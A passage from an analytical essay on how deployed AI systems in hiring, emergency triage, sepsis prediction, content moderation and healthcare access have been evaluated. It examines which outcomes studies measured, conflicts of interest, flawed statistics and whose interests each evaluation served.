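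According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, applicants judge a selection procedure partly by its relevance to the job, the chance it gives them to perform, its consistency, the explanations they receive and whether they are treated with respect. The planned survey items covered the relevance of the questions and whether the recruiter valued the applicant's time, but not whether rejected applicants had received a reason, which job seekers at Jobindex wanted.

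Of the applicants who could choose their interviewer and did so, 78% picked the AI. This is good evidence that most of them didn't object to it, but weaker evidence that they thought it was the better interviewer, because the AI was available at any hour, including straight after the invitation. The AI also phoned people who hadn't yet chosen, explained how it worked and asked them to decide. Those who picked it had slightly lower test scores (3.14 against 3.37 out of 6 for language), so stronger candidates may be more likely to want a person.

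The AI reached applicants sooner, but recruiters then took longer to decide. Among remote applicants who started work, the median time from application to first day was 22 days with the AI and 19 with a human, a difference that could be due to chance. Jabarian and Henkel measured the days until a decision, and an application presumably spent most of those days in a queue. Their figures don't show how many minutes a recruiter spent on each application, so they can't confirm the statement in eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* that recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews.

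The AI is also not clearly cheaper than human interviewers at Philippine wages. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, plus $10,000 to set up the system. The firm would recover the set-up cost after 8,475 interviews at the lowest AI price, but never at the highest, because each AI interview would then cost more than a human one.

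The recruiters are the end users, but the experiment doesn't measure their workload or job security. They did predict the results in a survey, and those who expected the AI to do worse outnumbered those who expected it to do better. In the same survey, 68% said AI would have a major effect on them personally, and only 12% thought the effect would be positive.

### What the researchers had planned to measure

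Researchers who choose their outcomes after seeing the data can pick the flattering ones. To guard against this, Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI*, set out their plan as the experiment began. It lists nine key outcomes: whether the applicant completed the interview, received an offer, accepted it, started work and stayed; the recruiter's score and comment; and the time until the interview and until the final decision. (Their registry entry, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025), shows that they uploaded a corrected plan 18 days later.)

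A recruitment firm records all nine measures in the course of its work. The plan also includes applicants' opinions, but lists them separately as survey variables. These priorities are reasonable for a study of whether hiring works, and applicants care about several of the nine measures, but a firm that wanted to know whether its process was fair would have started with a different list.

The paper reports on all nine in some form, which is reassuring, although the plan left some details open. The plan didn't specify how long a recruit had to stay to count as retained, so the paper uses the firm's own standard of one month. The plan also called for comparing the time until a final decision, but the published comparison covers only remote applicants who went on to start work. It leaves out how long applicants who got no offer waited to hear, and they made up about nine in ten applicants in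 both groups.

The firm decided what share of applicants went into each group and supplied the data, but took no part in the analysis. On 1 August 2025, after the experiment had ended, Jabarian became the firm's unpaid Chief AI Economist and renewed a research partnership with it for five years. That gives him a reason to stay on good terms with the company, although the plan predates the appointment. The experiment seems to have changed how the firm works, since Jabarian says in Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* that PSG now uses randomised trials when it introduces its own AI.

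The revised paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), goes beyond one-month retention and reports that the hired workers' productivity did not decline. Productivity is closer to what the client companies want, since they pay for people who can do the job. Other experiments measure outcomes only at an earlier stage. *Better Together* (2025), with 36,862 applicants, reports that AI-assisted interviews raised the pass rate in the final round of selection by 20 percentage points. Passing that round shows that the employer's interviewers liked a candidate, but those interviewers may share the earlier recruiters' blind spots.

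### The triage tool in three emergency departments

Levin and colleagues evaluated a triage tool called TriageGO using figures from an earlier study by Taylor and colleagues, published in NEJM AI in 2025. That study compared three departments in one US health system before and after they introduced the tool, and patients were not assigned to it at random. The data cover 174,648 visits in the 180 days on either side of each launch. The departments started using the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, which makes it less likely that a single event, such as a wave of Covid-19, explains the results.

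The departments assigned quite different urgency ratings afterwards. In the table, every patient not rated 3, 4 or 5 is assumed to have been rated 1 or 2.

| Urgency level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (most urgent) | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4–5 (least urgent) | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |

The number of patients in the top two levels hardly changed, while over 12,000 more went into the bottom two, where departments can often treat them on a fast track. The median stay fell by 19 minutes, or about 16 after adjusting for other differences between the two periods. Neither the shorter stay nor these counts show how many critically ill patients the tool rated too low.

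The results also depend on the nurses, who could accept or overrule each recommendation. If some of them ignored the tool, the average understates the benefit to patients whose nurses followed it. The benefit should also be smaller at a hospital with more sceptical staff.

Levin and colleagues excluded 3,925 visits in which the patient left before the department decided whether to admit or discharge them. Some of these patients had presumably given up waiting, and they would have been among those who gained most from a shorter queue.

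### Two values for the same rollout

Levin and colleagues calculated what the rollout was worth from a hospital manager's perspective and from what they call a public-policy perspective. Both calculations start from the same revenue. Visits rose by 9.6%, from 81,464 to 89,259, and revenue rose by $15.44 million, from $138.3 million to $153.7 million.

The researchers assumed the hospital's costs rather than measuring them. They set its original spending at 94.2% of its revenue, which comes to $130.3 million, or about $1,600 a visit. They then applied two rules for how costs grow when more patients arrive.

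The manager's rule treats 70% of costs as fixed, because an emergency department has to keep staff and equipment ready day and night. Another 20%, for supplies and drugs, grows with the number of visits. The remaining 10%, for labour such as overtime and agency nurses, grows with the total hours of care. Those hours rose by only 2.9%, because shorter stays offset most of the extra visits. The extra margin is then:

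- Fixed costs: no change
- Supplies and drugs: $26.06 million × 9.57% = $2.49 million more
- Overtime and agency staff: $13.03 million × 2.87% = $0.37 million more
- Extra margin: $15.44 million − $2.87 million = $12.57 million

Under the public-policy rule, costs grow in proportion to revenue. The hospital spends 94.2% of the extra $15.44 million, or $14.54 million, and keeps $0.90 million.

Levin and colleagues describe the second rule as a constant cost per visit, but in their figures costs are a constant share of revenue, and revenue per visit rose slightly. At a constant cost of $1,599 a visit, the gain would be about $3.0 million, more than three times the published figure but less than a quarter of the manager's.

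The choice of rule has a large effect on what a hospital should be willing to pay. Suppose a department with more patients than it can handle becomes 5% more efficient and treats 5% more people. By the manager's rule, each extra visit brings in $1,698 and uses $320 of supplies and drugs, so it adds $1,378. By the public-policy rule, it adds only $98. Spreading these sums over all visits gives the most that the tool could cost per visit before the hospital lost money on it:

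- Manager's rule: $1,378 × 0.05 / 1.05 = about $66
- Public-policy rule: $98 × 0.05 / 1.05 = about $4.70

At $20 a visit, the tool would be worth buying by the first rule but not by the second. A department with no queue of extra patients could save only on overtime and agency staff, so even by the manager's rule it should pay no more than $8 a visit.

Levin and colleagues recommend the manager's rule to hospitals, and they are probably right for decisions about the next year or so. A department that is already open all night doesn't need a new building to treat a few more patients. The rule becomes less realistic over a longer period, since a hospital that keeps taking more patients will eventually need more nurses and rooms.

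Both calculations also favor the tool by counting all 7,795 extra visits as its effect. If the total hours of care stay the same, a stay that is 5% shorter makes room for about 5.3% more patients, not 9.6%. Some of the increase might have happened anyway, for example because people were returning to hospitals after the pandemic. Counting only the 5.3% would reduce the manager's figure to about $5.9 million.

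The name "public policy" is also misleading. Both calculations measure the hospital's operating margin, and both count the $15.4 million as income, although it came from the government programmes, insurers and patients who paid for the care. These payers would want to know what they got for the money. They may have got good value, since some of the extra patients might otherwise have waited longer or gone without treatment, but neither calculation includes that benefit. Neither counts a missed heart attack unless it changes what the hospital spends or earns. Both also leave out the nurses, who handled 9.6% more visits without extra staff.

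Levin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model the patient's perspective, but note that shorter stays are good for patients too. Members of the team have published separate papers on faster treatment of chest pain and on equity in triage. Both subjects are closer to what patients care about, but the economic model does not account for either.

The evaluators had a considerable stake in the result. Johns Hopkins University developed the tool and licensed it to Radiometer, a Danaher subsidiary, which sells it. Danaher funded the study. Levin and a co-author work for a Danaher company and, like the university, are entitled to royalties. In all, six of the eight authors disclosed a past or present tie to Danaher or its subsidiaries. However, they published the model, so hospitals can replace its assumptions with their own costs and sceptics can check the arithmetic.

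### A triage comparison with many outcomes and a weak design

A hospital in Istanbul tried a different triage tool and tracked a much wider range of outcomes. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, Boğa (2026) compared Infermedica, which asks about symptoms and recommends an urgency level, with two standard scales, the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester Triage System. Nurses used each system on 6,000 adults over 23 days in autumn 2024. The study measured waiting times, complications, deaths, satisfaction, resource use, triage errors and legal complaints, which together cover most of what patients and managers want.

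Infermedica did best on every measure. Patients waited 15 minutes on average with Infermedica, 25 with the Emergency Severity Index and 35 with Manchester. Complication rates were 4.4%, 7.2% and 10.3%, in the same order, and the odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with Manchester.

There are good reasons not to believe these results. The paper describes the study as both randomised and observational. If the hospital assigned patients at random, the two groups should have been about equally ill on arrival. But 20.0% of the Manchester group were in the "poor" risk category, compared with 9.9% of the Infermedica group, even though the category is supposed to depend on vital signs, symptoms and preliminary diagnoses. Either the Manchester patients were sicker to begin with, in which case we would expect more of them to die, or the triage system influenced how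 staff classified patients.

The number of deaths is puzzling as well. The confidence interval for the odds ratio is narrow, from 0.32 to 0.47. An interval that narrow would normally require about 500 deaths among the 12,000 patients in the two groups. That is hard to credit in a study that excluded anyone who needed immediate life-saving treatment. (The exclusion also means that the study can't show whether Infermedica recognises such patients.)

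The satisfaction scores look odd too. All the scores in the Infermedica group were 8 out of 10 or higher, and all those in the Manchester group were 8 or lower. The table lists 6,000 scores for each system, but only 12,800 of the 18,000 patients completed the survey.

The paper reports 57 triage errors among 6,000 patients assessed using Infermedica and 162 among 6,000 assessed using Manchester. But reviewers read only 300 charts per group, so these rates correspond to about 3 and 8 errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper's significance tests appear to treat all 6,000 charts in each group as reviewed.

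The ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after data collection ended. It waived patient consent on the grounds that the study involved no direct intervention beyond standard care. Yet the hospital normally used a simple three-colour system, and the nurses needed 24 hours of training to use the three replacements.

Boğa warns repeatedly that the study can't establish cause and effect. Infermedica omits these warnings from its leaflet about the results, whose headline says that its AI triage "outperforms traditional methods in the emergency department". The company correctly states that it neither conducted nor sponsored the study. It also uses the more flattering comparison, in which the odds of death were 61% lower. Compared with the Emergency Severity Index, they were 39% lower. A hospital manager who saw only the leaflet would reasonably think that a large independent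 trial had shown that the product saves lives.

### Deleting and hiding posts

A randomised trial of moderation is hard to justify when it means leaving threats of violence up for some users. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) avoided this problem in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, a study of Facebook comments. Cheng worked for Meta, which owns Facebook. Facebook's classifier for violence and incitement had two thresholds. Facebook hid a comment from the default view if it scored above the lower threshold, and deleted it and warned its author if it scored above the higher one. Comments just above a threshold are much like those just below it, so comparing what happened after each comes close to an experiment.

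The thresholds didn't decide every case. User reports could bring down a comment that scored below the line, and other systems could spare one that scored above it. The researchers allowed for this with a method called fuzzy regression discontinuity. In its simplest form:

effect of a deletion = jump in the outcome at the threshold / jump in the share of comments deleted

Suppose Facebook deletes 20% of the comments just below the line and 70% of those just above it. If commenters just below the line later break the rules 1.0 times on average, and those just above it 0.9 times, a deletion reduces later violations by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2 per commenter.

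The data covered 412 million comments by US users from the summer of 2022, before platforms began using LLMs for moderation. Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking in threads with 20 comments or fewer, even among other participants. It also reduced later rule-breaking by the person who wrote the comment. These commenters posted less at first and gradually returned to about their previous rate, but the drop in rule-breaking lasted. Hiding a comment had little or no effect on any of these outcomes.

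Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted rule-breaking as the number of later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, so the platform's own enforcement determined what counted as a violation. A user who learned to word threats so that the software missed them would appear to have improved. So would a user who lost a harmless comment and then avoided the subject. The return to normal commenting suggests that deletion didn't silence most authors, which matters to them and to a company that depends on activity. But nobody asked the people who had been threatened whether they received fewer threats. The method also covers only comments close to a threshold, so deleting an unmistakable threat could have a different effect.

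Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) have since looked more directly at whether moderation makes people afraid to post. In *Who, Why, and How*, they studied what Reddit users did after losing a post. Users whose posts a bot had removed were more likely to follow the rules afterwards, and less likely to censor themselves, than those who had dealt with a human moderator. Measuring self-censorship comes much closer to posters' own concerns than counting later violations does. The study is observational, though, and bots may mostly handle simple breaches, such as a missing tag, that are easy to correct and don't upset anyone.

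Platforms can run true experiments on offensive posts that don't clearly break their rules. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users in each. In the first, in 2022, Nextdoor hid comments that a user had reported and that its own model rated as likely to be removed. This cut views of offensive comments by only 12%, because many people had seen them before anyone reported them. In the second, which began in late 2023, software scored each new post and comment for toxicity and kept those scoring 0.70 or more out of the newsfeed, which cut views of offensive posts by 95%.

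Grüning and Katsaros then looked for effects on other behaviour, including how often people visited, how many posts and adverts they saw, how much they wrote and how much of it was offensive. They found no significant effect on any of the 11 other measures in the first trial or the 13 in the second. They conclude that filtering makes offensive content less visible without changing what users do.

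This is mildly good news for the platform, since hiding offensive posts didn't reduce visits or advert views. It is disappointing for anyone who hoped a calmer feed would encourage quieter neighbours to join in. But a person who just wants to see less abuse might call the second trial a great success. The researchers treated the 95% drop as a check that the filter was working, and looked for its benefits in other outcomes.

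The 95% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the same toxicity score apparently determined both which posts were hidden and which post views counted as offensive. As with Meta's plan to use AI for both enforcement and measurement, any abuse the software missed would also be missing from the statistics. Harmless posts that it misjudged would have been hidden and counted as successes. Someone would also have had to ask people whether they enjoyed Nextdoor more without the offensive posts, because a person may visit just as often and feel much better about it.

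## Independent studies of systems already in use

Outsiders can avoid the circular scoring of the second Nextdoor trial by judging a system already in use against a standard that neither its operator nor its vendor chose. Most of the best-known studies of this kind predate 2025, and several of the systems have since changed.

### Predicted cost and actual illness

Many US health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so they use software to rank patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used ranking tools. They cite industry estimates that health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

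The tool predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Sicker people tend to cost more, and most health systems want to control their spending, so cost was a plausible target. But Black patients have less access to care, so the US health system spends less on them than on equally ill white patients.

A tool can predict cost accurately and still be biased on illness. Suppose each chronic illness costs $2,000 a year to treat in white patients and $1,500 in Black patients, and the tool selects everyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000. A white patient qualifies with six illnesses, but a Black patient needs eight. If every prediction were exactly right, an evaluator who compared predicted with actual costs would find no error for either group. The evaluator would find the bias only by comparing how many illnesses patients in each group need to qualify.

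Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern in real records. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients and had more signs of uncontrolled illness. The researchers then simulated a selection without the bias. They replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff for automatic selection with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the patients selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. In other words, Black patients would have received 465 of every 1,000 places instead of 177. (The figures are easy to misread as a Black patient's chance of getting help.)

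Changing the criterion therefore reversed the conclusion for Black patients, even though the cost predictions were the same. The simulation measured health by the number of chronic conditions, which is also a proxy and misses undiagnosed illnesses. People with poor access to care probably have more of those, so even 46.5% may be too low.

The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth Review's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Together they then looked for better variables to predict. A score that combined predicted illness with predicted cost cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. This large improvement came from changing only the outcome predicted, the first of the seven choices in the earlier table. But the test used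 the manufacturer's data, so it doesn't show that any hospital installed the new score or changed which patients it helped.

### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2021, more than half of US hospitals and health systems used records software from Epic Systems. The company also sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals, covering 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The table counts an alert whenever the score reached 6.

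| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33%, so it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Its precision was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation, reassessing patients at every high score to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours would have taken 109 assessments per case. The AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

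Much of that gap comes from how each side defined sepsis and dated its onset. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic used cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. But hospitals differ in what they bill as sepsis, and clinicians sometimes miss it. The Michigan team used federal surveillance criteria and a second rule that combined diagnosis codes with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. They also left out scores that the model produced after a clinician had intervened.

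Timing mattered especially because the original model used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the patient's score jumps at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria at three o'clock. An evaluator who counts any alert before three would credit the model with almost three hours' warning, although the doctor already suspected sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a later study by Kamran and colleagues, which found that the original model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when only predictions made before treatment counted.

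Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan work, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients. The Michigan definition was closer to the one federal agencies use to judge hospitals on sepsis. Epic's definition made the model look better than it did by the criteria of either patients or hospital managers.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital should tune the model before using it. Jercich notes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the researchers' threshold, a score of 6, was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but raised the share of missed cases above 67%, and the AUC is the same whatever threshold is chosen.

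Epic had a better argument in the 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who did not get antibiotics in time, because they had the most to gain from an alert. They were 7% of all patients with sepsis, though Jercich's article says that the model found only 7% of the patients whom clinicians missed. Of the 1,709 patients the model missed, about 40% (roughly 680) also got antibiotics late. So the model flagged about a fifth of the patients whom doctors were slow to treat, and it raised 38 alerts for every such patient it found. A patient might well think that worthwhile even if the nurse who has to answer the alerts does not.

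The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the original model, covering 922,754 patients, and found an AUC of 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals.

### The revised sepsis model

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it to customers in August 2022. The criticism may still have influenced the model's later development. The new model uses an international consensus definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, and health systems can train it on their own patients' records.

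*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's updated model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The model's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, this time in line with what Epic had reported. The original model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the updated model's precision was 13% to 26%, about twice that of the original. But staff would still have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

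The 60% sensitivity figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. The researchers followed this advice and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, sensitivity there falls from 60% to about 42%. Doctors may have recognised some of these patients without help, but the model gave no usable warning for any of them.

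The definition of sepsis still makes a large difference. Dutta and colleagues ran the new model at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, without showing the scores to staff. They compared the scores from 198,494 encounters with each of three definitions. The precision and warning times in the table are for thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms.

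| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Precision | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

A vendor could truthfully quote the 0.94 measured under SEP-1, the definition the government uses to judge hospitals, even though about 14 of every 15 alerts would be false for a nurse using the same definition. Precision is lower under SEP-1 partly because it counts fewer patients as septic, but this doesn't reduce the nurse's work.

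The new model also did better on timing. Its AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before staff ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But it fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. So some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis may still come from doctors already suspecting it.

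Neither study could count untreated patients as sepsis cases, though these are the patients the hospital failed most badly. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that their version of Sepsis-3 counts only people who eventually had a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis was never treated is therefore recorded as not having it, and an alert that correctly identified her would count as a false alarm.

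Patients presumably care most about whether the alert saves lives, but there is little evidence on that. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that Epic's model might reduce deaths. That study, a before-and-after comparison by Cull and colleagues, reported 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital. It identified sepsis from billing codes, so if the alert led staff to record milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even if the alert saved no lives.

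In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and three years after the replacement became available, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the original model. It reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new one.

### Meta's treatment of Arabic and Hebrew posts

In May 2021, during violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories, Palestinian users and campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram were suppressing their posts. Others complained about antisemitic posts that stayed up. The Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, recommended that an independent body examine whether Meta had moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned the review from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy and business network with more than 300 member companies. Meta (2022) says it had begun planning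 such a review before the Board recommended one.

BSR judged Meta by the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which expect companies to avoid infringing people's rights and to address any harm they are involved in. The relevant rights included freedom of expression and assembly, political participation, non-discrimination, bodily security and freedom from incitement, so the review covered both people who posted and people whom posts put at risk. BSR examined internal data and individual cases, and interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by its decisions.

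The review, published in September 2022, found that Meta had wrongly removed some posts and missed some violations in both Arabic and Hebrew. It wrongly removed more Arabic content per user, and its software flagged Arabic posts as possible violations at much higher rates. Hebrew posts that broke the rules were more likely to stay up. One reason was that Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking reviewers in the weeks before the crisis. The Arabic software was probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, and Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who didn't understand it.

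Some errors came from people rather than classifiers. A worker at an outsourcing company added #AlAqsa to a blocklist after copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. Meta then hid the hashtag from search results, although people were using it to write about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Each wrongful removal could also add a "strike" that made the user's account less visible, and the strike stayed in place if the user didn't appeal.

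BSR found no intentional bias, but several cases of unintentional bias against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. Some of this bias came from Meta's rules rather than from mistakes in applying them. Meta prohibited praise of organisations on its list of dangerous groups, even for what they did as a government. Hamas, which governs Gaza, was on the list, so Palestinians could not share some kinds of political content that Israelis could share about their own government. A precision score would count these removals as correct because the posts broke Meta's rules. BSR reached a different verdict because it also assessed the rules themselves against human rights.

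The evidence on error rates is weaker than the evidence that errors happened. BSR had no data on how often Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules, so it could not say how much removal would have been right in each language. If more Arabic posts broke the rules, Arabic speakers could have suffered more wrongful removals per user even if the system was equally precise in both languages, as in the earlier example of the two forums. Meta had no metric for violations left up. It also didn't count hate speech by target, so BSR couldn't tell whether antisemitic posts had increased. Meta supplied the internal data, which BSR considered unsuitable for detailed publication. BSR also stated that its review was not an audit.

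Access Now, a digital rights group, welcomed BSR's review as proof of what it had long said about the censorship of Palestinian content. BSR's finding of unequal effects supports the group's complaint. But the group also called Meta's censorship "fundamentally biased", which could suggest that Meta meant to silence Palestinians, and BSR found no evidence that it did.

### What Meta adopted

BSR made 21 recommendations. In 2022 Meta agreed to implement ten and parts of four more, promised to assess the feasibility of six, and declined one. It added that publishing its response did not mean it accepted the findings. In its final update, Meta (2025) reported that it had fully implemented 16, was still working on one, and would take no further action on four.

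The 16 recommendations Meta counts as "complete" include some that it had only ever agreed to implement in part, such as giving more staff and resources to the channels outside groups use to report urgent problems. They also include four that Meta says it was already following before the review. It had counted those four under "no further action" in earlier updates.

Some of the changes were still substantial. Meta launched a classifier for Hebrew and stopped outsourced staff from adding terms to blocklists without approval. In November 2024 it introduced a system that sends Arabic posts to the reviewers most likely to know the dialect. Meta expects this system to reduce errors but gave no error rates from before and after its introduction, so Palestinian users can't tell whether it has.

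Two of the rejected recommendations would have given affected people information they lacked. One was to tell users exactly how a post had broken the rules, which would have helped them appeal. Meta said it already did this in the vast majority of cases and had higher priorities than covering the remainder. The other was to track how much hate speech is aimed at particular groups, such as Jews, Muslims or gay people. In 2022 Meta had called this difficult to measure and warned of the risk of profiling. By 2025 it cited a lack of resources and said policy changes across the company took precedence. Without these figures, nobody can use Meta's published data to check what those groups say about the abuse they see.

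### The audit of pymetrics

The best-known independent study in hiring took place at the vendor's invitation. The vendor, pymetrics, sold a service that used machine learning to screen job applicants. The company told employers that it tested each model for bias before use and, if necessary, retrained the model until it met the four-fifths rule. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, describes how four computer scientists at Northeastern University checked that claim.

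The auditors set out to check whether the software ran this test as pymetrics described it, and whether it contained hidden problems that could lead to unfair results. They had agreed on these questions with pymetrics beforehand. They concluded that pymetrics had implemented the test correctly, so the verdict did not change.

This result is more informative than many of New York's later audits, in which the auditor only calculated ratios from whatever data the client supplied. An outsider who can examine how a vendor builds its models can discover whether a safeguard exists or is only a marketing claim. But this audit used the vendor's own criterion. As with New York's audits, employers couldn't learn from it whether the service found good recruits, and applicants couldn't learn whether it recognised their abilities.

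The dispute over independence is about the terms on which the auditors worked. pymetrics paid for the audit, and its staff were among the eight co-authors when Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues published an academic paper about it, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). Critics of such arrangements can reasonably object that a company being audited shouldn't help choose the audit's questions and then help write up its findings. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined both the results of early audits of hiring software and the incentives behind them.

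This arrangement can be defended. The paper argues that audits should be practical and constructive so that companies have more reason to take part, and no law required pymetrics to give auditors access. Agreeing the questions in advance also prevents either side from dropping one after seeing the answer, a benefit clinical researchers would recognise. The auditors published their own report, separately from the joint paper. Separate authorship of the academic paper would have had little downside and removed one of the objections, but it would not have broadened the audit's questions.

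The result is also dated. Harver, another hiring-technology company, bought pymetrics in 2022, and the audit covered only how models were built in 2020.

### The evaluation of Babylon GP at Hand

Few evaluations have tried to answer several parties' questions at once. One that did examined Babylon GP at Hand, a general practice in England's National Health Service (NHS) that offered patients video consultations by smartphone 24 hours a day (Salisbury, 2020). Babylon also promoted an AI symptom checker, but the evaluation covered the whole service, so it is only partly evidence about AI.

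NHS England had formally objected to a large expansion of GP at Hand. In March 2018, it and the local health body that funded the practice invited bids for an independent evaluation worth £250,000, according to Digital Health's *Funding model for GP at Hand 'not appropriate', Ipsos Mori review finds* (2019). The research company Ipsos MORI won the contract and worked with the York Health Economics Consortium, with advice from Chris Salisbury, a professor of primary care.

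Each party had a source of evidence. *Does Babylon GP at Hand reveal the future of general practice?*, a summary of the project, lists them:

- For patients, a survey of people registered with the practice, compared with similar patients in the national GP survey, and interviews.
- For staff, interviews with the practice's GPs.
- For funders, anonymised data on who registered and how often they consulted, and NHS data on their use of other services.

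The evaluators also interviewed people elsewhere in the health service about how general practice might develop. Postelnicu adds in *Third-party evaluation of Babylon GP at Hand looks at its impact* that England's care regulator had separately rated the service good overall but in need of improvement on effectiveness.

The verdict on the service depended on who was judging it. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported that patients were very satisfied but that few older people or people with complex needs used the service. Other practices could therefore be left with the patients who cost the most to treat.

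Suppose, using invented numbers, that a practice has 10,000 patients and receives £150 a year for each. 8,000 are healthy and cost £100 each, while 2,000 have complex needs and cost £350 each, so the practice breaks even. If 2,000 of the healthy patients move to a smartphone service, the practice loses £300,000 in income but saves only £200,000. The smartphone service receives the £300,000 and spends £200,000. The NHS adjusts payments for age and other factors, which should narrow the gap but may not close it. A satisfaction survey would not have revealed this problem, because every respondent could be happy with their own care. The evaluators advised policymakers to consider a different way of funding such services.

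The evaluation was "not able to fully address" whether the service was affordable, which was one of the funders' main questions. It also couldn't establish whether the service made people healthier, because patients chose to join. Matching them with similar people in a survey can't remove every difference between those who want a smartphone GP and those who don't. None of the listed sources compared the symptom checker's advice with what was wrong with the patient, so the evaluation couldn't show whether the AI was safe.

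These gaps were never filled. Babylon collapsed in 2023, and another company, eMed, took over the practice. When a member of parliament asked whether the government would commission an independent review of its work with Babylon and the outcomes, the health department said it had no plans to and referred to the 2019 report (Parallel Parliament).

### Who let the researchers in

The sepsis researchers could check Epic's figures without its permission because their own hospitals held both the scores and the patients' records. Obermeyer and colleagues likewise worked with data from a health system that used the tool. Healthcare has the most independent studies that contradict a vendor, probably mainly because someone other than the vendor holds the evidence and has a reason to look at it.

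The hospitals in these studies mostly belong to large academic health systems with researchers on staff, so a small hospital can't assume it would get the same results. In the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37, because the patients differed and each system had tuned the model to its own records. If a hospital like Michigan's, which needed a threshold of 14, copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss far more than 40% of its cases.

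In hiring, the vendor and the employer hold the records, and neither has much reason to share them. Wilson's page *Algorithm Audits* distinguishes audits his group does without a company's permission from those it does with willing companies. Researchers without permission can send an employer pairs of invented applications that differ only in the name or age and compare the replies, but they can't look inside the model or follow real applicants. Researchers with permission can see more, but only at companies that expect to do well in the audit. Neither method can show how rejected applicants would have performed, because that would require an employer to hire some people its software had turned down.

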